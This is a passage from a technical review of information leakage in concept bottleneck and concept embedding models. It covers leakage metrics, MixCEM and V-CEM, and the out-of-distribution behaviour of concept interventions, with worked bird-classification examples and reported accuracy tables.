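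The result for hard CBMs is also a slightly weaker check than it looks. Parisini and colleagues hold that hard CBMs contain no leakage by definition, because the concept encoder and label predictor train separately and only zeros and ones pass between them. Separate training prevents the label predictor from learning to use the encoder's mistakes, but those mistakes can still carry information about the label. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* describes leakage in hard concepts as weaker but still present.

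### Four causes of leakage

Parisini and colleagues then used the scores to test what makes models leak, and identified four causes.

- The concept representation is too expressive. A logit can take any value, so it has room for more extra information than a probability, and a vector has more room still.
- The concept set is incomplete. The label loss then rewards the encoder for passing on the missing information under some other concept's name.
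- The label predictor has the wrong form for the task. A linear predictor cannot compute XOR from two true concepts, for example, so joint training pushes that computation into the concepts themselves.
- The concept loss has too little weight. The encoder can then move a concept's value away from the truth at little cost whenever this improves the label.

The third cause is easy to overlook because it can produce leakage even when the concepts are complete and perfectly annotated, as in the 2022 XOR experiment. A developer who sees a high score might pay for more annotations when a label predictor with one hidden layer would have been enough.

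The fourth cause has the cheapest remedy in a scalar CBM, which is to raise λ. The same remedy works poorly in a CEM.

### What the scores show for CEMs

Researchers can measure the extra information in a CEM's displayed probability, in the two vectors c⁺ and c⁻, or in the embedding that mixes these vectors. The mixed embedding matters most for task and interconcept leakage because the label predictor receives it.

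Replacing a number with a vector also makes the scores harder to compare. The scores are estimates of mutual information from a limited number of examples, and a few thousand photographs that cover a line densely are sparse in 16 dimensions. The bias of the estimate therefore depends on the vector length. A CEM with 16 entries per concept might score higher than a scalar CBM or a CEM with 8 entries partly because of this bias. Comparisons are safer between CEMs with vectors of the same length, for instance when only the weight of the concept loss changes.

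In the 2025 preprint, Parisini and colleagues reported substantial leakage in CEMs regardless of the hyperparameters, including the concept loss weight λ. Stronger concept supervision reduces leakage in scalar CBMs but did not eliminate it in CEMs. This is unsurprising given the architecture. In a scalar CBM, the concept loss pushes each concept's single number towards 0 or 1, which leaves little room for other information. In a CEM with 16-entry vectors, the concept loss depends on the 32 entries of c⁺ and c⁻ only through one weighted sum, so the entries can change in 31 independent directions without affecting it. Raising λ makes the sum more accurate but does not constrain those directions.

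In the third kind, alignment leakage, the vectors that match a concept's true value contain more information about the label, before mixing, than those that don't. The other two scores don't isolate this difference between the two halves of a concept's representation, because they measure the information in the representation as a whole.

The preprint and the journal version present these findings differently. The preprint used the heading "CEMs are not interpretable" for this part and described "dramatic leakage". In the 2026 version by Parisini and colleagues in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, the abstract presents CEMs as a case study. It describes their concepts-task leakage as "present by design" and also reports interconcept and alignment leakage. It no longer includes the claim about every choice of hyperparameters.

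The later wording is fairer to the 2022 design. CEMs were designed to carry information that an incomplete concept set misses, so a high task score on its own mostly confirms that they work as intended. Espinosa Zarlenga has since defended some of this leakage. It is harder to defend the findings that CEMs store one concept's value in another concept's embedding and that the vector a user selects is more informative than its alternative, because CEMs were not designed to do either. Parisini and colleagues expect similar problems in other architectures built on CEMs, such as IntCEM, though they say that each needs its own evaluation.

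### Why good corrections are not enough

Parisini and colleagues reject intervention performance as a measure of interpretability for CEMs, although responding well to corrections is the natural argument for these models. For scalar CBMs, they accept that intervention performance can show leakage but not rule it out, even when accuracy rises. If accuracy falls when a user supplies true concept values, the label predictor must have learned to rely on values that differ from the true ones, so the model leaks.

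Alignment leakage shows why. A CEM that separates crows from ravens might have "black wings" as one of its concepts. Both species have black wings, so the concept's true value doesn't help tell them apart. In this example, the vectors have a single entry, with c⁻ = 0 for every photograph, c⁺ = 1 for ravens and c⁺ = −1 for crows. A positive score means "raven". In two photographs, glare has lowered the probability of black wings to 0.1, and the other concepts push each prediction slightly the wrong way.

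| Photograph | Score from other concepts | Score before correction | Score after setting "black wings" to true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raven | −0.3 | −0.2 (crow) | 0.7 (raven) |
| Crow | 0.3 | 0.2 (raven) | −0.7 (crow) |

The same correction changes the model's prediction to raven for one bird and crow for the other, and both are now right. If the user had insisted that the wings were not black, both predictions would have stayed wrong. Confirming the wing colour only made the model use a vector that contained the species, but an intervention test would give the same result for a model that had learned to use wing colour.

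The intervention loss that Parisini and colleagues used as a benchmark fails in the same way. In the CelebA experiments for IntCEM, a CEM was about 19 points more accurate than an independent CBM after all six corrections. With the independent CBM's accuracy as the reference, the CEM's loss is about −19 points. The loss should be zero for a model without leakage and positive for one with leakage, but here it is strongly negative because the leaked information remains after the corrections and improves accuracy.

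This weakens the case against CEMs a little. The main evidence that the leakage scores work is that they correlate with intervention loss in scalar models, and that test is unavailable for CEMs if interventions cannot reveal their leakage. The CEM results therefore depend more on how the scores are defined and how well they are estimated. The architecture and the earlier experiments also suggest that CEMs leak, so that conclusion is safe enough, but the exact amounts are less certain.

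### The impurity scores

The earliest dedicated scores measure only information about other concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced the Oracle Impurity Score (OIS) and the Niche Impurity Score (NIS) in their 2023 work on metrics for concept representations. They were motivated partly by two CBMs trained on three independent concepts, one with probabilities in the bottleneck and one with logits. The two models had the same concept and label accuracy but very different correlations among their learned concepts.

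To calculate the OIS, one trains a small network for every pair of concepts to predict concept j from the representation of concept i. The AUCs of these networks fill a k × k table, π(Ĉ). A second table, π(C), contains the AUCs when the networks receive the true value of concept i instead. The score is

OIS = 2‖π(Ĉ) − π(C)‖ / k,

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. No AUC difference should exceed 0.5, so the factor 2/k keeps the score between 0 and 1.

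For the yellow-underside model, the breast probability predicts belly colour with an AUC of 0.875, whereas the true breast colour gives 0.5. The other three entries are the same in both cases, so the OIS is 2 × 0.375 / 2 = 0.375. The small networks can take inputs of any length, so the OIS also works for vectors, which made it a common choice for CEMs. Raman and colleagues used it in their study of related concepts and found that, on most of their datasets, CEM representations were less pure than representations built from the true labels. It is hard to score better than that baseline, because the OIS uses the true labels to define purity.

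Parisini and colleagues list several weaknesses of the OIS. It cannot detect task leakage, which they consider the larger problem. For example, if the embedding for "black wings" encodes tail shape, which is not a labelled concept, the OIS may stay at zero. The score is often fairly high for hard CBMs, where it should be near zero. It also varies so much between calculations for the same model that differences between models are rarely significant. The 2023 paper argued that the score is robust to the choice of small network, but that doesn't show how much it varies between training runs.

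The formula probably explains both the high values and some of the noise. Squaring the differences removes their sign, so a representation that contains too little information raises the score just as one with too much does. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues intended this, since they also wanted to capture missing information, but it means a hard concept with ordinary prediction errors counts as impure. Squaring also prevents random errors from cancelling out. If every AUC difference is off by 0.05 in either direction, the OIS of a perfectly pure model is 0.1, however many concepts there are. The calculation is also slow. For the 112 concepts of CUB, the pairs of different concepts alone require 12,432 small networks.

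The NIS measures information that several representations hold jointly. Suppose the unit for "yellow throat" contains a random bit, and the unit for "yellow crown" contains the same bit, flipped whenever the bird is large. Neither unit alone reveals anything about size, so the OIS does not detect this information, but the two together determine whether the bird is large.

For each concept, the NIS ranks all the representations by their correlation with the concept's true value. Those with a correlation above a threshold β form the concept's "niche". A classifier then predicts the concept from everything outside the niche, and the score averages its AUC over all concepts and values of β from 0 to 1. A score near 0.5 means the representations outside the niches contain nothing useful for predicting the concepts, and a score of 1 means the information about every concept is spread throughout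 the bottleneck.

According to Parisini and colleagues, the NIS is very high for hard CBMs and tends to fall as leakage rises, which would make it misleading as a leakage score. One likely reason is that it does not subtract the score that the true concepts would get. Suppose two balanced concepts have a correlation of 0.6 and a model reproduces their true values perfectly. When β is below 0.6, both concepts are in each other's niche, so nothing remains outside and the AUC is 0.5. When β is above 0.6, each concept is outside the other's niche and predicts it with an AUC of 0.8. The NIS is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.62, even though the representations contain no extra information. CUB's concepts are highly correlated, so the effect could be large there.

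Both scores also ignore which part of the image a concept prediction depends on. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) describes "locality leakage", in which a concept's prediction depends on parts of the input outside the region the concept describes. On a dataset of images with two objects, both scores indicated clean concepts, even for models with high locality leakage. The scores compare outputs with true concept values, so they cannot detect when a model predicts breast colour correctly from the tail. The paper's own metrics measure whether a concept prediction changes in response to changes in parts of the input, and the paper presents them as a complement to the impurity scores.

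### Information beyond the whole concept set

The CTL score examines one concept at a time. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* asks instead what the representations add about the label once all the true concepts are known. Its measure is the conditional information

I(Y;Ĉ|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|Ĉ,C),

and the paper estimates each term with a classifier. One classifier predicts the label from the true concepts, and the other predicts it from the true concepts and the model's representations together. The average negative logarithm of the probability each gives to the correct label estimates the remaining uncertainty. The leakage is the difference between the two.

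In the first example of leakage, crows always got a probability of 0.7 for "black wings" and ravens 0.9. The first classifier gets only the true concepts, so it can do no better than give each species a probability of 0.5, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. If the second classifier learns to give the correct species a probability of 0.9, it leaves 0.15 bits. The estimated leakage is the difference, 0.85 bits, which is slightly below the true value of 1 bit because the second classifier is imperfect.

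A bad second classifier can make the estimate negative, although the true value cannot be. If it overfits and gives the correct species a probability of only 0.4 on new photographs, it leaves 1.32 bits of uncertainty and the estimate is −0.32. Some of the paper's tests on artificial data produced negative estimates. The tests had up to 10,000 examples with 500 or 2,500 features and 50 or 200 concepts, and the researchers controlled how many features influenced the concepts. When more features influenced the concepts, less information could leak, and the estimates fell in nearly all settings. XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, gave the most reliable results. Random forests often produced negative estimates, and their estimates changed little with the actual amount of leakage.

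All of those representations were simulated, so the tests did not involve a trained concept model. In a preliminary experiment with joint soft CBMs trained on artificial data, leakage fell as λ rose. The paper suggests dividing the estimate by I(Y;X|C), all the label information in the input that the concepts leave out, to get the share of it that leaks. That would need a third classifier, which predicts the label from the raw input. The paper does not test the measure on CEMs or on photographs.

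The measure also gives a very different result for the yellow-underside model. The true breast and belly colours together determine the label, so the representations have no uncertainty left to remove and the conditional leakage is zero. However, the same model has a CTL excess of 0.5 bits, and correcting its concepts lowers accuracy by 25 points. Both results are correct, because conditional leakage measures whether the bottleneck as a whole contains information about the label that the annotations lack, while the CTL excess reflects that the number called "yellow breast" does not mean what its name suggests. A user who reads and corrects individual concepts needs to know about the second problem, so a conditional score of zero would offer little reassurance, especially when the concept set is complete.

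### Adding a bottleneck during training

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace this extra information to the training objective. A CBM's concept loss requires each representation Zⱼ to contain everything about its concept Cⱼ, but no term limits what else Zⱼ can contain, so the standard objective doesn't impose the restriction that the word "bottleneck" suggests. In the worst case, one representation could encode the whole image and still satisfy the concept loss.

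A logit CBM can encode extra information with very little concept loss. Suppose the model gives "black wings" a logit of 5 for every crow and 9 for every raven. The logit then separates the two species perfectly, although the concept loss is only about 0.007 for crows and 0.0001 for ravens.

The Minimal Concept Bottleneck Model (MCBM) adds a penalty on I(Zⱼ;X|Cⱼ), the information that a representation contains about the input beyond the concept's true value. This quantity is hard to calculate, so the model adds a small component, the representation head, that predicts Zⱼ from the true concept alone. The penalty measures the distance between the encoder's distribution for Zⱼ given the input and the head's distribution given the concept. If the two are the same for every input, the representation contains no information about the input beyond the concept.

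For a yes-or-no concept, the head has a fixed target of 3 for "true" and −3 for "false". Both distributions are normal with a variance of 1, so the penalty reduces to half the squared distance between the encoder's output and the target. The penalty is (5 − 3)²/2 = 2 for the crow's 5 and 18 for the raven's 9, which pushes both outputs towards 3. During training, the encoder also adds random noise with a variance of 1, which hides small differences. With averages of 5 and 9, a classifier could still tell the noisy values apart 98% of the time. If the penalty brings the averages to 2.9 and 3.1, this falls to 54%.

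The penalty also gives corrections a clear meaning. When a user marks a concept as true, the correction sets its value to 3, which the encoder was trained to produce, rather than to a percentile of the training logits. Almudévar and colleagues report that their models are easier to interpret and respond better to interventions than the alternatives they tested.

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* uses a related regularizer, which penalises the information that the concept layer contains about the input while preserving its information about the label. This can remove irrelevant detail, such as the background of a photograph. But leaked information about the species is useful for predicting the label, so this regularizer is less likely to remove it, whereas the MCBM penalty applies to leaked information whether or not it is useful.

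This strictness limits accuracy. If every representation depends only on its concept's true value, the label predictor cannot be more accurate than the true concepts allow. Almudévar and colleagues argue that CEMs may be less interpretable than ordinary CBMs, and that the chosen concept set fundamentally limits any attempt to escape the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

The limit can be far below a CEM's accuracy on real data. In Marcou and colleagues' experiments on incomplete AwA2, a CEM was almost 16 points more accurate than a linear classifier that received the true concepts. A fully minimal model with a linear label predictor would therefore be less accurate than the CEM by at least about that much, and by more if it mispredicted concepts. With the complete concept set, the linear classifier made no errors, so the penalty need not reduce accuracy.

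A weaker penalty would keep some of the accuracy and some of the leakage. V-CEM makes a similar compromise for vectors.

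## Corrections on unfamiliar inputs: leakage poisoning and MixCEM

People are most likely to correct a model when its input is "out-of-distribution", meaning unlike its training data, such as a bird photographed through fog or a noisy x-ray. Nearly all the intervention tests so far used images from the same collection as the training data, so their results may not hold for out-of-distribution inputs.

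In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025), Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that corrections help CEMs much less on unfamiliar inputs. The expert supplies the true values, but the vectors those values select still come from the damaged image. They call this leakage poisoning because the extra information that helps a CEM on familiar images now misleads its label predictor.

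### How a correct answer can select a damaged vector

The earlier one-concept CEM for telling ravens from crows shows how this happens. Its label weights are (1, −1), its bias is 1, and a positive score means "raven". Suppose it receives a clear photograph of a raven and a noisy one.

| | Clear photograph | Noisy photograph |
|---|---|---|
| "True" vector for "large", c⁺ | (2, 0) | (0.2, 2.2) |
| "False" vector for "large", c⁻ | (0, 1) | (0.1, 2.5) |
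| Predicted probability of "large" | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Score before correction | 0.3 | −1.32 |
| Score after setting "large" to true | 3 | −1 |

The noise makes the backbone produce a latent code unlike any it produced in training, so both vectors computed from it are wrong. The birdwatcher gives the same correct answer for both photographs, but on the noisy one the score barely changes and the model still predicts "crow".

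In a scalar CBM with a score of 4p − 2, the same correction would set p to 1 and give a score of 2, no matter how noisy the photograph is. In a CEM with 112 concepts, correcting all of them still selects 112 vectors that come from the same damaged code.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues looked for this effect in a CEM trained on CUB. In t-SNE plots, the bottlenecks of noisy photographs formed a separate group from those of clean ones, even after every concept had been corrected. The plots show that the vectors differ but not that the difference causes errors, so the accuracy results matter more.

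### Accuracy after every correction

The main experiments used complete and incomplete versions of CUB and AwA2, as well as CelebA and CIFAR-10. The main corruption was salt-and-pepper noise, which set up to 10% of an image's colour values, chosen at random, to their maximum or minimum. An appendix gives the default strength as 0.1%, presumably a slip for 0.1. A simulated expert corrected concepts, or groups of related concepts, in random order.

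The comparison included post-hoc CBMs, which convert an ordinary trained network into a concept model. For each concept, a linear classifier finds a direction in one of the network's layers, and the label predictor uses the image's position along these directions. A residual version also uses the network's features directly to predict the label.

| Label accuracy (%) | Clean, none corrected | Clean, all corrected | Noisy, none corrected | Noisy, all corrected |
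|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint soft CBM on CUB | 71.0 | 98.0 | 14.4 | 98.0 |
| Post-hoc CBM on CUB | 69.0 | 83.5 | 3.8 | 83.8 |
| Residual post-hoc CBM on CUB | 71.8 | 88.1 | 4.3 | 50.3 |
| CEM on CIFAR-10 | 80.1 | 90.6 | 32.9 | 75.3 |

The two post-hoc models provide the clearest evidence for leakage poisoning. They predict concepts about equally well and differ mainly in the side channel. With every concept corrected, the side channel raises the score by almost 5 points on clean photographs but lowers it by more than 33 on noisy ones.

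The CEM's result on CIFAR-10 is less dramatic because the poisoned model partly recovered. Corrections more than doubled its accuracy on noisy images, but it still ended 15 points below its accuracy on clean ones.

### A minimum standard for corrections

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a standard called bounded intervenability. After a person corrects some concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best possible classifier that receives only those concept values. In the dataset of crows, ravens and goldfinches without the concept "large", a classifier given only the true wing and beak values can be at most two thirds accurate. A model should therefore reach at least two thirds on noisy photographs once a birdwatcher has corrected both concepts. If its accuracy is lower, the birdwatcher would be better off identifying the bird from the two concepts alone.

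Models should also stay accurate when the concept set is incomplete, but this conflicts with the aim of making corrections work on unfamiliar inputs. To make up for a missing concept, a model has to keep information from the image after concepts are corrected, and it can then keep damaged information too.

The best possible classifier is hard to compute for every combination of concepts, so they approximated it with a small network that receives 0.5 for each unknown concept. In training, each concept had a 25% chance of being unknown, so on CUB the network trained with about 84 known concepts. A user who has just started correcting will have supplied far fewer. The network's accuracy with so few known concepts could be well below the true optimum, which would make the standard too easy to meet after the first few corrections.

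### How MixCEM limits the damage

MixCEM, short for Mixture of Concept Embeddings Model, keeps image-dependent information in its vectors but reduces it when the model is uncertain about the concept. It handles each concept i in five steps:

1. The model learns two fixed vectors, v⁺ᵢ and v⁻ᵢ, which are the same for every image.
2. Two linear layers compute image-dependent residuals, r⁺ᵢ and r⁻ᵢ, from the latent code.
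3. A scoring function shared by all concepts computes the concept probability pᵢ from v⁺ᵢ + r⁺ᵢ and v⁻ᵢ + r⁻ᵢ.
4. The model scales down the residuals according to its uncertainty, so that c⁺ᵢ = v⁺ᵢ + (1 − H(pᵢ))·r⁺ᵢ, and likewise for c⁻ᵢ. H(pᵢ) is the entropy of the probability in bits, which is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when pᵢ = 0.5.
5. The probability mixes c⁺ᵢ and c⁻ᵢ as in a CEM, and a correction sets the mixing probability to 1 or 0.

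The factor 1 − H(pᵢ) gates the residual. It is 0 at a probability of 0.5, about 0.53 at 0.9 and about 0.92 at 0.99. A correction changes the mixing probability but not the gate, which still depends on the model's own estimate. If the gate used the corrected value, the entropy would be zero and the whole residual would pass through.

Suppose the fixed vectors for "large" are (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the noisy photograph produces residuals of (−1.8, 2.2) and (0.1, 0.5). Without a gate, adding the residuals to the fixed vectors would give the CEM's damaged vectors. A concept probability of 0.2 gives a gate of 0.28, so c⁺ is about (1.50, 0.61). Setting "large" to true now gives a score of 1.89, so the model predicts "raven".

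The gate depends on the model being uncertain about damaged images. If the model had given "large" a probability of 0.01, the gate would be 0.92, the corrected score would be −0.68 and the prediction would still be "crow". To reduce such overconfidence, MixCEM uses Platt scaling after training, which converts each concept's logit z into a new probability σ(az + b). The values of a and b are fitted on validation data while the rest of the model stays frozen. If a = 0.3 and b = 0, a probability of 0.01 becomes 0.20, and the corrected score is about 1.9 again.

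MixCEM also sets residuals to zero at random during training, so the label predictor learns to work without them. At test time, it draws 50 versions of the bottleneck with different residuals set to zero and averages the predictions. Like a CEM, it uses RandInt with a probability of 25%.

### Training the fixed vectors

The training loss has three terms:

L = L_label(y, f(ĉ)) + λ_c · L_concept(c, p) + λ_p · L_label(y, f(v̄))

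The first two terms are the same as in a CEM. In the third, v̄ is a bottleneck made only of fixed vectors, chosen according to the true concept values. This term therefore measures the label error after an expert has corrected every concept and all the residuals have been removed. It is similar to the intervention loss of the Res-SCBM, except that the Res-SCBM keeps its residual.

In the raven example, the fixed "true" vector gives a score of 3, so this loss is about 0.05 for a raven. The fixed "false" vector gives −1, so the loss is about 0.31 for a crow, and training will push that score lower. If "large" were missing from the concept set, crows and ravens would have the same fixed vectors, and the average loss for the two species could not fall below 0.69. Residuals that separate the two species would still reduce the first loss term.

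### MixCEM on clean and damaged images

On clean images without corrections, MixCEM's label accuracy was within 1.5 points of the CEM's on every task. Its concept AUC was 0.3 to 2.1 points lower.

| Label accuracy (%) | CUB | Incomplete CUB | AwA2 | Incomplete AwA2 | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint soft CBM | 71.0 | 56.5 | 87.5 | 76.3 | 77.0 | 24.2 |
| ProbCBM | 68.2 | 60.6 | 85.3 | 67.1 | 64.8 | 31.7 |
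| CEM | 76.7 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 90.1 | 80.1 | 34.9 |
| IntCEM | 73.3 | 72.6 | 89.5 | 88.7 | 78.5 | 36.9 |
| MixCEM | 76.5 | 74.5 | 89.9 | 88.7 | 78.6 | 35.6 |

When an expert corrected concepts on clean images, MixCEM matched or beat IntCEM, although MixCEM does not train on simulated correction sessions. On noisy images, its largest gains were on incomplete AwA2, where it was up to about 48 points more accurate than the CEM and 41 points more accurate than IntCEM. The next table shows MixCEM's accuracy on that dataset as the expert corrects more concept groups.

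| Share of groups corrected | None | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 88.7% | 93.0% | 94.8% | 96.3% | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| Noisy images | 16.7% | 33.7% | 45.4% | 59.0% | 72.4% | 83.7% |

Before any corrections, MixCEM was no better than the CEM on these noisy images (16.7% against 17.4%), so most of the benefit requires an expert who has time to correct many concepts. MixCEM's final 83.7% is about 10 points higher than the 73.8% that a post-hoc CBM without a side channel reached on both clean and noisy images. MixCEM's residuals apparently contribute some useful information from the noisy photographs.

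MixCEM met the standard of bounded intervenability on most tasks, but failed to on CIFAR-10 and for a short stretch on CelebA. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute this to unreliable concept labels in both datasets. The training settings may also have contributed on CIFAR-10, because it was the only task where they set λ_p to 0.1 instead of 1, which weakens the training of the fixed vectors.

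### Other kinds of unfamiliar input

Salt-and-pepper noise is convenient for testing but rare in real photographs. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also tested the models on blurred, rotated, rescaled and downsampled images. When they reduced photographs to a quarter of their size and corrected every concept, MixCEM was up to about 20 points more accurate than the CEM and IntCEM.

A more natural change replaced handwritten digits with photographs of house numbers. The models had been trained to judge whether eleven handwritten digits add up to more than a quarter of the maximum possible sum, with concept labels for only five of the digits. After those five concepts were corrected on the house-number images, MixCEM's AUC was about 7 points higher than IntCEM's and 3 points higher than ProbCBM's. It was also 31 points higher than the CEM's, but that gap is less informative because the researchers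 had trouble getting a CEM to perform well on the task.

Koh and colleagues created TravelingBirds, a version of CUB in which each species appears against a particular kind of background in training and the backgrounds change in testing. For instance, the background for yellow-headed blackbirds changes from aircraft carriers to saunas. With an incomplete concept set, MixCEM was the most accurate model on the new backgrounds, and its lead over IntCEM exceeded 10 points after all corrections. With the complete set and no corrections, ProbCBMs, scalar CBMs and Hybrid CBMs did better than MixCEM.

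An unfamiliar background may also fail to trigger the gate, because a familiar-looking bird in a sauna may not make the model uncertain about its beak. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues showed that concept entropies rise on noisy CUB photographs, but entropy is only an indirect sign that an input is unfamiliar. It can also be high when a beak is in shadow in an ordinary photograph, and the gate would then remove information that might have helped. Platt scaling cannot guarantee the right level of uncertainty on unfamiliar images, because it uses familiar validation data. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues credit the fixed vectors for the results on TravelingBirds, because these vectors force the model to use the same representation whatever the background.

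Another approach, used by an earlier kind of concept model called GlanceNets, is to detect unfamiliar inputs separately. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues left GlanceNets out of the comparison because these models have no way to make corrections work once the detector has flagged an input.

### Which parts of MixCEM matter

The ablations, which vary or remove one part at a time, suggest that the loss on the fixed vectors matters more than the other additions. Most of the ablations used incomplete CUB with a quarter of the training data.

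- Lowering λ_p made corrections less effective on both clean and noisy images. Results were stable from about λ_p = 1 upwards.
- Removing random residual dropout made little difference on incomplete CUB, but corrections on noisy CelebA images became less effective.
- Platt scaling helped on noisy images from incomplete CUB and AwA2 and slightly hurt on CelebA.
- RandInt helped much less than in a CEM, probably because the third loss term already trains the model for corrections.

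None of these ablations switches off the entropy gate, so its contribution is unclear. A model with fixed vectors, ungated residuals and the same loss might do nearly as well.

Corrections also remained effective when the researchers removed the concept loss by setting λ_c to 0. They see this as further evidence that the third term prepares the model for corrections. A good response to corrections therefore does not show that a model can predict its concepts, since the third term trains the fixed vectors on true values whatever the model predicts.

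MixCEM is somewhat larger and slower than a CEM. On CUB with 16-entry vectors, the fixed vectors add 2 × 112 × 16 = 3,584 parameters, less than 1% of a CEM's parameters outside its backbone. Each pass through the CUB training data took 50 seconds, compared with 30 for a CEM and 54 for IntCEM, although other jobs on the shared machines may have affected these times. Prediction was about 4% slower than with a CEM. Users also have to choose λ_p and the dropout rate, and decide whether to calibrate.

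### V-CEM's simpler approach

V-CEM needs no gate, because a correction replaces the whole embedding with a fixed vector. Its training objective comes from variational inference, a method for approximating probability distributions that are hard to calculate. De Santis and colleagues assume that each concept value has its own normal distribution of vectors, centred on μ⁺ or μ⁻ with a variance of 1. For each image, the encoder predicts another normal distribution with mean μ̂ and variances σ², and the model draws the embedding from it. The loss is

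L = (1/k)·L_concept + 0.1·L_label + 0.05·L_match

where L_match measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the fixed one. For each concept it equals

½[‖μ̂ − μ‖² + Σ(σ² − 1 − ln σ²)],

where μ is the centre that matches the concept's value and the sum runs over the entries of the vector. If μ⁺ is (2, 0), the encoder's mean is (1.4, 0.8) and both variances are 1, the term is ½(0.36 + 0.64) = 0.5. Training pulls the mean towards (2, 0), so the label predictor sees similar vectors before and after a correction.

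The next table shows accuracy on familiar inputs and a cohesion score, which is close to 1 when the embeddings for "true" and "false" form two tight, well-separated groups.

| Dataset | CBM accuracy (two-layer label predictor) | CEM accuracy | V-CEM accuracy | CEM cohesion | V-CEM cohesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even digits | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.9% | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Digit sums | 68.6% | 69.8% | 73.1% | 0.65 | 0.85 |
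| CelebA | 51.0% | 64.5% | 64.5% | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Restaurant reviews | 72.5% | 80.1% | 79.6% | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Film reviews | 86.5% | 86.8% | 87.9% | 0.45 | 0.67 |

De Santis and colleagues created unfamiliar inputs by replacing each input x with (1 − θ)x + θε, where ε is random noise and θ rises from 0 to 1. They then corrected a growing share of the concepts that the model got wrong. The CEM barely responded to these corrections, while V-CEM responded about as well as scalar CBMs. V-CEM also beat ProbCBM on every dataset except the film reviews. ProbCBM's cohesion on that dataset was only 0.50, so a higher cohesion score does not always mean a better response to corrections.

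De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only random noise and that V-CEM cannot detect unfamiliar inputs. The noise is especially artificial for the reviews. It can't be added to words, so they presumably added it to the text's numerical representation.

V-CEM and MixCEM differ most when the concept set is incomplete. Once a user has corrected every concept, V-CEM uses only its fixed vectors, even for a clear photograph. MixCEM can still use its residuals to make up for a missing concept, but they may let some damaged information through. Neither paper compares the two models directly.

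### How far the evidence goes

The V-CEM experiments, run by a separate team with different datasets and a different kind of noise, support the finding that CEMs respond poorly to corrections on noisy inputs. The evidence for MixCEM's advantage comes from its designers' own experiments, which used three training runs per model.

Both papers also simulate an expert who knows the true concept values however badly the input is damaged. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues acknowledge that MixCEM may fail to block all the harmful information if the damage prevents a real expert from recognising a concept, because the expert then cannot correct it. For example, a birdwatcher cannot identify the shape of a beak hidden by fog in a photograph.

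## Can leakage be harmless? The 2026 dispute

Since 2021, most researchers have treated leakage as a defect to remove, or at least to contain, as MixCEM does. At the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2026, Espinosa Zarlenga argued that accurate concept-based models often need some leakage and that the right training can make it harmless. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) replied that his conditions for harmless leakage do not guarantee that even an accurate correction helps. Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote that reply, as did Christopher Banerji, who also worked on the leakage scores of Parisini and colleagues.

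### The case for leakage

The argument starts from incomplete concept sets, which limit the accuracy of any model that predicts labels from its concepts alone. For example, a model that classifies crows, ravens and goldfinches without a concept for size can be at most two thirds accurate, because it can't tell crows from ravens.

Language models and image-text models could be used to find the missing concepts automatically, but Espinosa Zarlenga points out that concept-based models built this way still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, so their concept sets are presumably incomplete too. The method also needs concepts that people can put into words and general-purpose models that can recognise them, which a specialised field may not have. He adds that in user studies people were unwilling to give up much accuracy for interpretability. If the concepts will always be incomplete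 and users insist on accuracy, the label predictor has to get the missing information from a source other than the concepts.

In *Position*, the slides for his conference presentation, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) sorts the usual objections to leakage into three claims: that it makes corrections unreliable, models less interpretable, and models unsafe. He doubts the first two but accepts the safety concerns as legitimate, though he considers shortcuts (spurious patterns that a network exploits) a problem of deep networks in general. That is fair for shortcuts but less convincing for leakage poisoning, which he and colleagues had demonstrated a year earlier, because poisoning concerns corrections and so only arises in models that accept them.

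### Two conditions for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. He divides each concept's representation Ĉᵢ into a concept component C̄ᵢ, which changes when the concept is corrected, and a residual Rᵢ, which stays the same. R stands for all the residuals, and the subscript −i means "every concept except i".

- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The residuals contain all the information about the label that the input has and the true concepts lack.
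- Localization: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). The concept component adds as much information about the label to the rest of the bottleneck as the true concept adds to the other true concepts.

In the three-species dataset, the photograph adds 0.67 bits of information about the species once the wing and beak colours are known. A residual that records whether the bird is large supplies all 0.67 bits, so the leakage is sufficient.

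Localization is stricter than it looks. All three species have black wings, so the true beak colour adds 0.92 bits to the wing colour. But if the residual already shows that a bird is large, the bird must be a raven and the beak adds nothing. Once the residual is known, the beak component therefore adds only 0.67 bits on average. This residual fails the second condition by a quarter of a bit, although it contains exactly what the concepts lack. The condition compares amounts of information, which can differ simply because size and beak colour are related.

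Neither condition involves the label predictor, so a Hybrid CBM could meet both and still fail to respond to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore claims only that benign leakage is necessary for a model that is both accurate and responsive to corrections when concepts are missing. The label predictor also has to use the concept components.

### Training with every concept corrected

To encourage benign leakage, he adds a term L_int to the usual training loss, with a weight λ_int. L_int is the label loss after every concept has been set to its true value:

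L_int = average of L_label(y, f(g(x | C := c)))

Here g(x | C := c) is the bottleneck for input x after all the corrections. For a CEM, it consists of the vectors that match the true concept values. The model computes these vectors from the image as usual.

A short proof connects L_int to sufficiency. After all the corrections, the bottleneck contains the true concepts C and the residuals R. The lowest loss that any label predictor can reach from these is the remaining uncertainty about the label:

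H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

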